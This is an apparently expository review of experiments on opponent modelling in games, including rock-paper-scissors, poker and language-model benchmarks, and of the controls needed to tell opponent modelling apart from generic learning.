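|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Experiment 2, first bot | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Experiment 2, second bot | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.28 |

The scores of 0.06 and 0.07 are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and all the others are above it. People therefore carried something over to the later games, which rules out a learner that only attaches values to named moves. Such a learner might discover that Scissors does well after it has played Rock, but it would learn nothing about Fire from that.

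Transfer to Fire-Water-Grass does not exclude rules that work regardless of what the moves are called. A player can always beat the level-1 bot by choosing the move that the player's own last move would have beaten, and the level-2 bot by copying the bot's last move. The researchers acknowledge that people could have found such rules without thinking about the bot's reasoning. The regret learner with six suggestions has both rules among them, so it could apply its preferences directly to Fire-Water-Grass.

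In the second experiment, one rule does well against both bots, although the experiment was meant to make people learn a different strategy for each. The rule is to copy the move you just beat after each win. Suppose you win with Paper against Rock. The level-1 bot plays the move that beats your last one, which is Scissors. The level-2 bot plays the move that beats your best reply to its last one. Your best reply to Rock is Paper, so it plays Scissors too, and copying its Rock beats either bot. A player who follows this rule after wins and otherwise moves at random averages 0.75 points a round against both bots. Players who already know the rule when they start Fire-Water-Grass average about 0.54 in rounds 2 to 6, which is more than people managed.

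The same rule works in the shootout, where it means shooting where the goalkeeper dived last time and missed. In the numbers game, copying only earns a draw, but after a win against either bot, going two steps up from one's own last move wins again. In rock-paper-scissors, that is the same move as copying. A player can therefore achieve the early scores without an opponent model, or even without knowing which bot is playing. Rounds after draws would be more informative. If both players have just chosen Rock, the level-1 bot plays Paper next and the level-2 bot plays Scissors, so each bot calls for a different reply.

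Practice is another possible explanation, because everyone played the games in the same order. The researchers argue that practice would also have raised early scores between the first and second bots within a game, and they found no reliable increase. A more direct check would be to give half the players an unfamiliar bot when the game changes. If those players did as well as the ones facing a familiar bot, the benefit would not come from knowing the opponent.

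The researchers also compared several models of how people chose their moves. One was a reinforcement learner, which learned the value of each move after each combination of last moves. Another used Bayesian inference to estimate whether the opponent was level 0, 1 or 2, and could carry that estimate into the next game. Over each whole experiment, reinforcement learning was the best-fitting model for the most people, followed by random play. The inference model was the best fit for only a few.

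This was puzzling, since the reinforcement learner can't carry anything over to a game with new moves. Round by round, the inference model fit better early in the later games, and reinforcement learning fit better afterwards. The researchers then fitted a model that could switch between inference, reinforcement learning and random play. In both experiments, it did better than a version without switching, even after a penalty for its extra parameters. Their explanation is that people start by reasoning about the opponent and move to habits that take less effort once they have enough experience of the game.

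That explanation is plausible and fits what happens to overtrained animals. But the researchers had not predicted the switch, and none of their models was a learner that chose among rules that don't name specific moves. Such a learner could also do well early in a new game, so the inference model's better early fit doesn't show that people were inferring the bot's level.

### Why several learning models fit the same choices

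Economists have had similar trouble using people's choices in games to work out how they learn. *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning* (Salmon, 2001) tested four statistical methods on simulated players whose learning rules were known, and all four had difficulty identifying the rule that had produced the data. If a method can't identify the learning rules of simulated players, its results for real people deserve little confidence.

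The two main candidates are reinforcement learning and belief learning, which includes fictitious play. A model called experience-weighted attraction includes both. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, set it out for matching pennies, which has the same structure as hide-and-seek. After round t, the player's attraction to move s is

A(s, t) = [φ N(t − 1) A(s, t − 1) + w π(s, t)] / N(t).

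Here π(s, t) is the payoff that move s earned or would have earned in that round. The weight w is 1 for the move that the player made and δ for the other move. The parameter φ sets how quickly old attractions fade, and N(t) = ρN(t − 1) + 1 measures the player's accumulated experience. The player then chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(λA), as in Hedge, with λ in place of η.

With δ = 0, ρ = 0 and N starting at 1, players learn only from payoffs they received, which is reinforcement learning. With δ = 1, φ = ρ and starting attractions that match some initial belief, the attractions equal the expected payoffs of a belief learner. Even a perfect estimate of δ would therefore show only whether a player learns from the moves they didn't make, which Hedge also does without an opponent model.

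In some games, choices can't even reveal δ. Suppose a seeker gains 1 for looking in the right place and loses 1 for looking in the wrong one. The seeker looks left and loses. A learner with δ = 0 subtracts 1 from its total for left. A learner with δ = 1 also adds 1 to its total for right, so the gap between its totals changes by 2 instead of 1. The gap changes twice as much for this learner after every possible result. If both learners keep running totals and forget at the same rate, and the δ = 0 learner has twice the λ, they make exactly the same choices.

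Paying 2 for a win and nothing for a loss would separate the two learners. After a loss, the learner with δ = 0 would change nothing, while the other would add 2 to its score for the move that would have won. This works only if players don't treat a payoff of zero as negative, which people may well do.

Ichimura and Bracht also point out that if players choose almost at random, λ is close to zero and the data contain almost no information about the rest of the model. This is likely when both players are close to equilibrium, since equilibrium play in matching pennies is random. Scripted opponents with clear weaknesses help, because players who learn will move away from random play. Matches against many different players also help, because the influence of a player's initial beliefs fades during a match and a longer match provides hardly any more evidence about those beliefs.

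Testing against weak opponents isn't always enough to separate an opponent model from a generic learner, because different learning rules often converge on the same behaviour. *Two Competing Models of How People Learn in Games* (Hopkins, 2002) shows that reinforcement learning with some experimentation and a randomised version of fictitious play have very similar average dynamics and, in many cases, the same long-run behaviour. The rounds just after the start, or after a change, are therefore more useful for telling learning rules apart than hundreds of rounds of settled play.

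Players may also change their learning rule during a match. Salmon found support for this in *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, after collecting extra kinds of data because the usual tests rarely rejected wrong models. Researchers can also ask players for forecasts. In *Comparing Learning Models with Ideal Micro-Experimental Data Sets*, Nyarko and Schotter found that people's stated beliefs predicted their choices far better than reinforcement learning or experience-weighted attraction did.

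A player can learn without winning more, so winnings alone can fail to reveal learning. In *Learning about learning in games through experimental control of strategic interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2012) had people play against programs that used these two learning rules. The programs were more sensitive than people to opportunities to exploit the other player, but they responded too weakly to increase their winnings.

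### Changing what players believe about the opponent

An experimenter can also keep the game and the opponent the same and change only what the player thinks the opponent is. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *The Social Bayesian Brain*, did this with 26 people. In one condition, they played hide-and-seek and believed they were playing against each other. In the other, they chose between two slot machines, only one of which would pay out each time. In both, they actually faced the same kinds of program, with the same choices and feedback. A learner that responds only to moves and payoffs should do equally well in each condition.

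In each session, the player faced one of four programs for 60 rounds. The simplest chose at random, picking one option 65% of the time. The second, 0-ToM (ToM stands for theory of mind), estimated the player's current tendency and played the best reply. The third, 1-ToM, assumed that the player was acting like 0-ToM and estimated what the player expected. The fourth, 2-ToM, also inferred whether the player was acting like 0-ToM or 1-ToM.

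People averaged 1.79 more correct choices than incorrect ones per session when they thought they were playing hide-and-seek, and 1.28 fewer when they thought they were gambling. This means they were right about 51.5% and 49% of the time, a small but statistically significant difference. The game's description made no difference against the random program, which suggests that people weren't simply trying harder in hide-and-seek. It made the most difference against 1-ToM.

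People also tended to repeat their own last choice and to pick the option that had just won when they played as gamblers, but did both less often as seekers. Devaine and colleagues found that models of players who reason about their opponent's beliefs fitted the choices better in hide-and-seek, while models without such reasoning fitted better in the casino. The most common model in hide-and-seek was 2-ToM.

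This is good evidence against a learner that ignores the description of the game, but weaker evidence that people were reasoning about beliefs. Everyone played hide-and-seek before the slot machines, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference. Some people also said afterwards that the slot machines followed complicated sequences fixed in advance, while the hiders responded to the player's choices. Somebody who thinks the sequence is fixed has no reason to look for the effects of their own moves.

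A generic learner that does look for those effects might do well. Devaine and colleagues found that a simple weighted sum of both players' recent moves predicted 72% to 86% of the choices of programs like these. They accept that people could in principle learn the right response that way with enough training, but they saw hardly any improvement during the sessions. Their comparison included learners that tracked sequences of the opponent's moves, but none that kept separate values for each combination of the two players' last moves, as the regret learners in the rock-paper-scissors benchmark do.

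More recent work has used opponents that change during the experiment. *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most people adapt when their opponents become more or less sophisticated, although individuals differ considerably. Xie and colleagues test language models with programs from the same family as Devaine's, and compare the models' forecasts with the programs' actual probabilities.

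A third description of the opponent would help to interpret the original result. The experimenters could tell some players that they were facing a machine whose payouts depended on their previous choices. If these players did as well as those who believed they had a human opponent, knowing that the opponent reacts would be enough to explain their performance, without supposing that they were thinking about the opponent's beliefs.

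## What happens when a program's information about its opponent is removed or supplied?

An experimenter can change the information available to a program while keeping the game and the opponent the same. If the program wins less without access to earlier hands, that information was contributing to its winnings. An increase in winnings when the program is given the opponent's actual rule for choosing actions shows that it had not already inferred everything useful about that rule.

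Suppose a bettor in the one-bet game wins 1.7 chips a hand on average against the calling station and the over-folder. It averages 1.4 without access to earlier hands, and 1.8 when it is given the opponents' calling rates in advance. Seeing earlier hands therefore adds 0.3 chips a hand, and faster or more accurate learning could add another 0.1. The best responses average 1.9, so the bettor also loses 0.1 by not making full use of the calling rates when it has them.

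However, every fixed bluffing rate averages 1.5 against this pair, so a bettor who averages only 1.4 must sometimes be checking winning cards. Only 0.2 of the 0.3 difference is an improvement on a good default, and the other 0.1 comes from playing badly when the earlier hands are missing.

### Hiding past hands from a poker program

Murgoci and colleagues built their program, AlphaExploitem, so that they could remove its memory cleanly. The program takes three inputs: its cards, the betting so far in the current hand, and a record of earlier hands against the same opponent. The record lists every action by either player and every card revealed, but no ready-made statistics, such as how often the opponent folds, so the program has to learn which patterns matter.

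A transformer, the type of neural network that language models use, condenses each past hand into a short list of numbers. Another transformer combines these lists into a description of the session so far. The current hand never enters this part of the network, so blanking the record removes only the earlier hands.

The program trained by reinforcement learning against strong earlier versions of itself, a wider collection of its old versions, and scripted bots with deliberate weaknesses (seven in Kuhn poker and eight in Leduc). Murgoci and colleagues kept another seven Kuhn bots and twelve Leduc bots for testing only. They trained eight copies of the program for each game and tested every copy with and without the record.

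| Average chips a hand | Leduc, training bots | Leduc, unseen bots | Kuhn, training bots | Kuhn, unseen bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem with past hands | 1.10 | 1.16 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| AlphaExploitem without past hands | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Best response to each bot | 1.53 | 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.24 |

The last row averages the published figures for individual bots, with one correction to the ceiling for an unseen Kuhn bot that alternates between the maniac and the folder every 50 hands. The published ceiling, 0.333, matches the best response to a bot that always uses the average of the two styles' probabilities, but a player who knew which style was in use could win 0.625.

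Without the record of past hands, the program kept 49% of its winnings against the training bots in Leduc and 45% against the unseen bots. In Kuhn, it kept only 24% and 30%, respectively. The record accounted for a slightly larger share of its Leduc winnings against the unseen bots than against the training bots, so the program had not simply memorised its training opponents. But the unseen bots are mostly milder versions or new combinations of the training bots' styles, such as a maniac that raises 75% of the time instead of 95%.

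### Was the program playing a good default?

Removing the record halves the program's winnings in Leduc, but opponent modelling did not necessarily produce the lost half. The program may play badly without the record because the input is unfamiliar. In training, the record was empty on the first hand of a session but never for a whole session.

Murgoci and colleagues consider this and still treat the drop as a lower bound on what past hands contribute, partly because the program without its record outscored equilibrium play in Leduc. By their figures, it did so against the training bots but not against the unseen ones, where it won 0.52 and equilibrium play won 0.535. In any case, the score to beat is that of the best fixed strategy, not equilibrium play.

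Kuhn poker is small enough that the best fixed strategy against the seven training bots can be computed exactly. When acting first, it bets only with a king. When acting second, it bets whenever the opponent passes. It calls a bet with a queen or a king and folds a jack. This strategy wins 0.23 chips a hand from the training bots, nearly three times as much as equilibrium play and more than twice as much as AlphaExploitem without its record.

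AlphaExploitem won 0.38 chips a hand with the record, which no fixed strategy could do, so it was certainly adapting to its opponents. It gained about 0.15 chips a hand over a good default, out of a possible 0.18. But its winnings fell by 0.29 without the record, so roughly half of that drop came from poor default play. In Kuhn poker, at least, the drop can be larger than the advantage over a good default.

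The results against the unseen Kuhn bots are less impressive. AlphaExploitem wins 0.10 chips a hand from them and only 0.03 without its record, so it does use the record. But the same fixed strategy, which was chosen only for the training bots and ignores the opponent, wins slightly more, about 0.12.

This comparison is a little unfair to AlphaExploitem, which also trained against strong players. The fixed strategy would lose 0.25 chips a hand to an opponent who knew how to beat it. A program that cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak has good reason to play cautiously, so some of AlphaExploitem's poor default play may have been sensible. The same calculation for Leduc needs a computer, and Murgoci and colleagues do not report it, so we don't know how much of the Leduc drop comes from poor default play.

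### Training another program without the information

A natural control is to train a separate program without the record, so that it never learns to depend on it. Murgoci and colleagues trained such a program against the same opponents. They report that AlphaExploitem won more from every bot than this program did, although neither won much from cautious bots such as the nit and the rock. Unfamiliar input is therefore unlikely to explain the whole Leduc drop.

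Even so, the retrained program may not find the best default, as an older experiment shows. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues trained neural networks to play a simple soccer game on a grid. In each game, the opponent either attacked or only defended its goal. One kind of network received information about the opponent's past behaviour, such as how often it had moved towards the player, and an ordinary network did not. Rewards ran from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

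| Network | Against the attacker | Against the defender | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| With opponent information, simpler design | 0.875 | 0.493 | 0.684 |
| With opponent information, several specialists | 0.870 | 0.486 | 0.678 |
| Without it, trained on both opponents | 0.811 | 0.498 | 0.655 |
| Without it, trained on the attacker only | 0.897 | 0.480 | 0.689 |
| Without it, trained on the defender only | −0.272 | 0.504 | 0.116 |

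The ordinary network that had trained only against the attacker did just as well as the networks with opponent information, although it had no information about the opponent's past behaviour and had never trained against the defender. So although the networks with opponent information beat the ordinary network that had trained on both opponents, this doesn't show that opponent modelling helped them. One default strategy did almost as well as using a separate specialist for each opponent, which would average 0.70, even though the attacker and the defender look like a counterbalanced pair.

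In another experiment, He and colleagues used records of people playing a quiz in which the first player to buzz gets to answer. Opponent information helped most against people who buzzed late. Against the latest group, the ordinary network lost about 1.0 point a question, while the networks with opponent information gained 0.6 to 0.8. Training the networks to also identify the opponent's type, much like the opponent-naming task in rock-paper-scissors, improved the simpler design but not the one with several specialists.

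### Giving the program the wrong history

Another control gives the program a record of the wrong opponent. While the program plays the folder, the experimenter supplies hands from an earlier session against the calling station. Before hand 41, for example, the program receives the first 40 hands of that session, so the input looks normal.

In the one-bet game, a bettor who responds perfectly to the record averages 1.9 chips a hand with the right record and 1.1 with the wrong one. A bettor who ignores the record scores the same with both, and so does a program that plays badly without a record but ignores the record's contents. If a program wins less when the records are swapped, it is therefore using information about the opponent.

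The experimenter should also give the program a record from a different session against the same opponent. If the program has learned the opponent's general habits, its winnings should hardly change. If they fall, the program may be relying on something particular to the current session.

Swapping in another opponent's history does not measure a program's advantage over a good default. If the experimenter picks the recorded opponent at random from the pool, a player who always makes the best response loses an amount equal to Riemer and colleagues' measure, R, which is often larger than the value of knowing the opponent. Murgoci and colleagues did not test AlphaExploitem with another opponent's history, but the test would be easy to add because it requires no new training.

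### Supplying the opponent's code

Language models that write game-playing programs can be given the opponent's complete rule. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) first tested whether models could reconstruct a hidden program from its play. It used 75 programs from five games, including poker. In each of five rounds, a model saw the hidden program play 20 opponents and could write up to five opponents of its own to test it. The model then wrote a program meant to make the same moves.

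The score compares the copy's action with the original's in the same situations. If the original bets 100 chips in poker, a copy that bets 90 makes a small error, and one that folds makes a large error. With the same basic tools, twelve models produced copies with 34% to 72% less error than a simple starting program. Poker was the easiest game, and the best system, which used better tools, reduced the error there by 87%. On average, writing test opponents worked only slightly better than watching.

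Rahmani and colleagues then asked whether the reconstructed code helped a model win. Five models wrote programs to beat a fixed opponent, and could revise them over five rounds after seeing the results. In one condition, the model received only the rules of the game. In another it also received the reconstructed code, and in a third the opponent's true code. The models played five opponents in each of four games:

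- BattleSnake, in which snakes compete for food and space
- Halite, a contest for territory
- RoboCode, a battle between simulated tanks
- RobotRumble, in which each side controls a team of robots

Poker was not one of the four, and the opponents were those whose code the models had reconstructed most accurately.

Averaged over the four games, every model won most often with the true code, less often with the reconstruction and least often with neither, though the true code may not have helped in every game. The three conditions gave nearly the same results for GPT-5, the strongest of the five models. The true code helped it at first, but the advantage shrank towards zero as GPT-5 improved its program from the game results alone. The advantage lasted for weaker models such as DeepSeek-v3.2 and Grok-4.1-fast, because they hardly improved from round to round without the code.

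Rahmani and colleagues also report that the code helped more where the model had a low win rate without it, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.81. This is weak evidence because the gain is the win rate with the code minus the win rate without it, so a model that was unlucky without the code automatically appears to gain more. If the two win rates were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation would still be about −0.71. The correlations also compare different opponents for the same model, so they do not show that weaker models gain more. The change over the five rounds is better evidence for that.

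A more serious difficulty in interpreting the main result is that the opponent's code is also an example of a good program, since the hidden programs were the 15 strongest of 40 in each game. A weak model could copy its best ideas and play better against everybody, without using anything specific to this opponent. This could also explain why the true code helped more than an imperfect reconstruction, and why the benefit lasted longest for the weaker models. The message that introduced the opponent's code also advised the model to write robust, well-tested code first.

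The remedy, similar to swapping the histories in poker, is to give the model the code of an equally strong program that is not its opponent, with the same advice. If this helps as much as the opponent's own code, the benefit comes from seeing a good program. If the opponent's own code helps more, the difference is a better estimate of how much knowing the opponent helps. Rahmani and colleagues did not include this condition.

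### How accurate does the information have to be?

A player can sometimes win a lot with a rough guess about the opponent. *The Effectiveness of Opponent Modelling in a Small Imperfect Information Game* (Hoehn, 2006) studied short matches of Kuhn poker against fixed opponents. The program estimated how often the opponent called with a queen and bluffed with a jack. After a set number of hands, it switched to the best response to its estimates. In 200-hand matches, the best time to switch was usually after about 40 or 50 hands, because later improvements in the model did not make up for the winnings lost while collecting data.

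Against one opponent, the program's strategy after 200 hands of data won 0.09 chips a hand on average, while equilibrium play lost 0.056. The program started by assuming that the opponent called and bluffed half the time, and the best response to that assumption won 0.021 chips a hand before the program had seen any hands. More than half of the improvement over equilibrium play therefore came from the starting guess, which happened to suit this opponent. An experimenter who compared the program only with equilibrium play would credit the whole improvement to learning.

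Hoehn also found that equally safe strategies can differ greatly in how much they reveal about an opponent. In Kuhn poker, one equilibrium strategy never bets when acting first, so a program using it in that seat learns nothing about how often the opponent calls with a queen. Even with better information, the program often failed to find the best response within 200 hands, although it usually found a good one. It did better than versions that learned only which of several prepared strategies won the most.

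Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, gave two planning programs models of their opponent and varied the models' accuracy. The programs played a simple war game in which two armies fight over a map, and they simulated possible futures before moving. One repeatedly makes random changes to a plan and keeps the improvements, and the other searches a tree of possible moves. Without an opponent model, both assume that the opponent will give no new orders.

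Against a cautious opponent that attacked only when it outnumbered the defenders ten to one, the programs won these percentages of 500 games:

| Opponent model supplied | Plan-changing program | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 49.6 |
| Correct model | 57.0 | 56.6 |
| Model of a bolder opponent | 48.0 | 51.8 |

Differences of a few percentage points over 500 games could be due to chance, but tests with 2,000 games per setting showed the same pattern. The plan-changing program benefited from a model of its opponent only when the model was nearly correct, while tree search usually benefited even from a poor model of a scripted opponent. In a tournament with many kinds of opponent, the plan-changing program won 57% of its games without a model and 51% to 54% with one.

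Goodman and Lucas suspected that the plan-changing program suffered because it relied on predictions further ahead. When they made it plan only one action ahead, moderately wrong models did less damage, but very wrong ones still hurt its performance, so planning distance explained only part of the difference between the programs.

The same description of an opponent can thus help one program and harm another. If a player does worse after receiving a description, the description may be wrong or the player may be using it badly. With scripted opponents, the experimenter can rule out an error in the description by supplying the exact rule the opponent follows. Experimenters have also given language models beliefs about their opponents in hide-and-seek to test whether the models act on those beliefs.

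## Do language models adapt to scripted opponents in rock-paper-scissors?

By the end of 2025, the best language models adapted to simple rock-paper-scissors bots faster than people did. There is good evidence that they responded to the bots' patterns, but how they did so is much less clear.

Rock-paper-scissors suits this question because equilibrium play gains nothing from a weak opponent, unlike in poker. It wins a third of rounds on average against any opponent, and if the bots are chosen suitably, no other fixed strategy does better.

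### The bots and the human baseline

Brockbank and Vul (2024) built 15 such bots and recorded how people played against them. According to *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs*, the data cover 411 people and 129,087 choices. Most people played one game of 300 rounds against one bot. They knew the bot's strategy was fixed but not what it was.

Seven of the bots follow a simple rule in 90% of rounds. In the table, moving up means changing to the move that beats the current one (Rock to Paper, Paper to Scissors or Scissors to Rock), and moving down means changing to the move that the current one beats. The third column shows what each bot tends to do after the player's Paper beats its Rock. The win rates come from *Understanding Human Limits in Pattern Recognition* (Cross, Brockbank and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the games of 218 people against these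 seven bots.

| Bot | Rule | Next move after its Rock loses to Paper | Winning reply | People's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up from its own last move | Paper | Scissors | 57.9–66.5% |
| 2 | Moves down from its own last move | Scissors | Rock | 57.9–66.5% |
| 3 | Moves up from the player's last move | Scissors | Rock | 57.9–66.5% |
| 4 | Copies the player's last move | Paper | Scissors | 57.9–66.5% |
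| 5 | Repeats after a win, moves up after a loss and down after a draw | Paper | Scissors | about 40% |
| 6 | Moves up after a win and down after a loss, repeats after a draw | Scissors | Rock | about 40% |
| 7 | Depends on the last result and on its own previous change of move | Varies | Varies | 34.1% |

A player who knew the rule could win about 90% of rounds. A player who ignores the history wins at most a third of rounds in the long run against each of bots 1 to 6, assuming the bots' occasional random moves are spread evenly over the three moves. Bots 1, 2, 5 and 6 end up making all three moves equally often against any fixed strategy. Bots 3 and 4 respond to the player's last move, so a player with a favourite move mostly loses to bot 3 and draws with bot 4.

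Steady winning therefore shows that a player is using the history, but not that they have worked out which bot they are facing. A player who moves up from their own last move after every win, and otherwise chooses at random, wins 77% of rounds against bots 1, 4 and 5 and 26% against bots 2, 3 and 6, for an average of 51%, so results for individual bots are more informative than an overall average. People won well over half their rounds against all four of the simplest bots, even though these call for opposite replies after a win, and they generally found the pattern quickly. They did only slightly better than chance against bots 5 and 6, and no better than chance against bot 7.

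The other eight bots are adaptive and always counter the move they predict. The simplest works like the habit-counting bot described earlier. The most complex keeps separate counts for each combination of the last result and the player's previous change of move.

### Four language models against the same bots

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B, in November and December 2025. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of the 15 bots, or 90,000 rounds. Before every move, the model received the rules, the game's full history and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. It did not see its own earlier reasoning, so it had to find the pattern again each time.

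All four models, like people, won far more than a third of rounds against the simplest bots. The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 had higher overall win rates than people, but lower than a player who knew the bots' rules could achieve. The largest differences were against bots 5 and 6, where these three models won clearly more than people and GPT OSS stayed close to chance. Neither people nor any of the models did much better than chance against bot 7.

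The stronger models won more than people mainly because they learned faster. They approached the best possible win rate sooner, but people eventually reached a similar level. GPT OSS's win rate instead fell as the game went on. The researchers suspect that it could not make good use of a long history.

The comparison with people is not quite fair, because the models had a written record of every round, while people saw each result as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. Some of the models' advantage in speed may come from this record. Giving people the same record would test this.

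People and models all did worse against the adaptive bots. People and GPT OSS won less than a third of rounds against the two hardest bots, which is worse than random play would have done. The three stronger models avoided being exploited but won only slightly more than a third. This is weak evidence of adaptation, since random play would have done almost as well.

Earlier models were much weaker. The researchers cite a similar experiment with ten-round games, published in 2024, in which GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 did better than random but worse than people. Some older models could predict that a bot would keep playing Rock but still did not choose Paper.

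### Programs that predict each player's choices

The researchers then looked for short programs that could predict each player's moves. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs and builds on the ones that score well. Each program receives the two players' latest moves and the payoff, updates its memory, and gives a probability for each next move. The search began with a program that always gave each move a probability of one-third.

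The search rewarded programs for being simple and for predicting games they had not been fitted to. For each kind of player, the researchers then picked the simplest program whose prediction score was within 0.005 of the best. Random guessing scores 0.333, and the program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491. For every player, the best program AlphaEvolve found predicted choices better than an extended version of experience-weighted attraction, and at least as well as a neural network.

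All the chosen programs combine learned values with an opponent model:

| Player | Learned values | Learns from moves it did not make | Opponent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 27 | No | 3 numbers, for how often the opponent makes each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 27 | Yes | 9 numbers, for how often each move follows each other move |
| GPT 5.1 | 27 | Yes | 27 numbers, for how often each move follows each pair of moves |
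| GPT OSS 120B | 3 | Yes | 3 numbers, as for people |

Each of the 27 learned values is for one of the player's three moves after one of the nine combinations of both players' last moves. A regret learner uses the same information when it takes the last round as context. GPT OSS's program keeps only one value for each move.

The researchers conclude that the stronger models won more because they kept larger models of their opponents. The learned values could also explain the difference, because a player that has learned the right 27 values can win about 90% of rounds against any of bots 1 to 6 without an opponent model.

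It is also unclear why a larger opponent model would help much against bots 5 and 6, where the stronger language models had their biggest advantage over people. These bots react to who won the last round, but the opponent models in the table record only the order of the opponent's own moves. Such a model can predict bot 5 during a winning run, when it always moves up like bot 1, but fails after a draw, when bot 5 moves down.

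Other differences between the programs might explain the result better. The language models' programs learn after each round from moves they could have made, while the program for people learns only from the move it made. The program for people also looks up its values using a running average of the opponent's moves rather than the exact last move, which would make it harder to learn a rule that depends on the last round's result.

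The sizes of the opponent models are also uncertain. The programs for the Gemini models and GPT 5.1 have opponent models of different sizes, but after refitting, each program predicted the other models' choices almost as well as those of its own model, with a gap of at most 0.017. People and GPT OSS have opponent models of the same size, yet people played much better.

The researchers say that a program can predict a player's choices without working the way the player does, and they treat the programs as hypotheses. They also checked whether other good programs contained the same ideas, and for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, nearly all of those they examined used learned values and most had an opponent model. However, the language model that wrote the programs was told to act as an expert in behavioural game theory, so it was likely to suggest both ideas anyway. It would be more informative to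 remove the opponent model from each program, refit what remained and see how much worse the predictions became.

### An agent that writes down its guesses

Cross and colleagues tested Hypothetical Minds, a language model agent with an explicit opponent model, so there is less doubt about how it works. The agent mainly used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It writes guesses about the opponent's strategy in plain English, such as "the opponent counters my last move", then keeps the five best and uses each to predict the opponent's next move.

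Each guess has a value V, which changes by 0.3(r − V) after each prediction, where r is 1 if the prediction was correct and −1 if it was wrong. Once a guess's value passes 0.7, the agent relies on it and stops producing new guesses. A guess that is right 85% of the time has an average value of 0.7. One random move by the bot can lower a guess's value from 1 to 0.4, and the agent then needs two correct predictions before it relies on the guess again.

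Cross and colleagues also gave the agent different kinds of help. In one condition, they gave it an example of a similar rule. In another, they told it which feature of the opponent's play to watch, such as whether the bot reacted to the previous result. In a third, they told it the actual rule.

| Win rate | Bots 1 to 3 | Bot 4 (copies) | Bots 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without help | 74–77% | Below 33% | Slightly above 33% |
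| With an example of a similar rule | Still high | 38% | 47% and 58% |
| With a hint about what to watch | Still high | 47% | 67% and 72% |
| Given the actual rule | Above 80% | Above 80% | Above 80% |

The agent did badly against the copying bot, which people beat easily. It often predicted that the bot would play the move that beats the agent's last move. After playing Rock, for example, the agent would predict Paper and play Scissors, but the bot would copy Rock and win. The agent's scoring system should quickly reject this guess, so the agent failed because it did not generate a better one. When Cross and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3, the agent beat the copying bot but struggled against bots 1 and 2.

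The agent could beat bots 1 to 6 once it had the right rule. It did nearly as well when choosing from a list of all seven rules as when told the correct one. Keeping one earlier guess helped a lot, but keeping more made little difference, and making the guesses more varied lowered the win rate. The main difficulty was therefore coming up with the right rule.

Bot 7 was different, because the agent still struggled against it when it knew the rule. The rule's description has nine conditions and is 352 words long. A poor score against this bot is therefore weak evidence that a player has failed to find the pattern, since the player may have found it but been unable to use it.

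GPT-4o adapted much less without the guessing system. It won between 14% and 50% of rounds against bots 1 to 4 when it reasoned step by step about the history. When it chose a move directly, it beat chance only against the copying bot. These results come from only three runs per bot, but they differ greatly from those of the stronger models of late 2025, which received only the history and an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy.

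### Changing the rules of the game

Language models learn the usual rules of rock-paper-scissors in training, so they might predict an opponent's move correctly but give a memorised reply. Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* by changing the game. They used eight model versions released between mid-2024 and mid-2025, including several versions of Claude with and without extended thinking.

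One variant reversed the rules, so that Scissors beats Rock, Rock beats Paper and Paper beats Scissors. Another kept the usual rules but made a win between Rock and Paper worth 3 points instead of 1. A third combined both changes. The prompt always stated the rules in force. Matches lasted 24 rounds, and one of the opponents was a bot that repeated a fixed cycle of moves. The table shows the average scores against this bot. The models had a plain prompt in every column except the one for step-by-step reasoning.

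| Model | Usual rules | Reversed rules | Reversed rules, step-by-step reasoning | Rock against Paper worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0 | −4.4 | −9.0 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | −12.4 | 18.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 15.8 | 34.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 12.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | −4.0 | 13.8 |
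| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | −8.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −6.2 | 34.8 |

Every model scored above zero under the usual rules, but seven of the eight scored below zero when the rules were reversed. A model that missed the pattern and played at random would average zero, so a clearly negative score suggests that the model had learned the pattern but was still choosing replies that win under the usual rules. For example, it might correctly predict Rock and play Paper, which now loses.

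Mistral Large gives the clearest example. When it chose each move by a majority vote among five answers, it won all 24 rounds in both matches under the usual rules. With the rules reversed and wins between Rock and Paper worth 3 points, it scored −40 in both matches, so it lost every round. It must have been tracking the cycle in some way to lose so consistently.

Reversing the rules can therefore make a model that responds to its opponent seem not to. When Georgousis and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, the four versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 all made a profit under the reversed rules. At least some of these models could work out the new replies, but did not do so reliably with a plain prompt.

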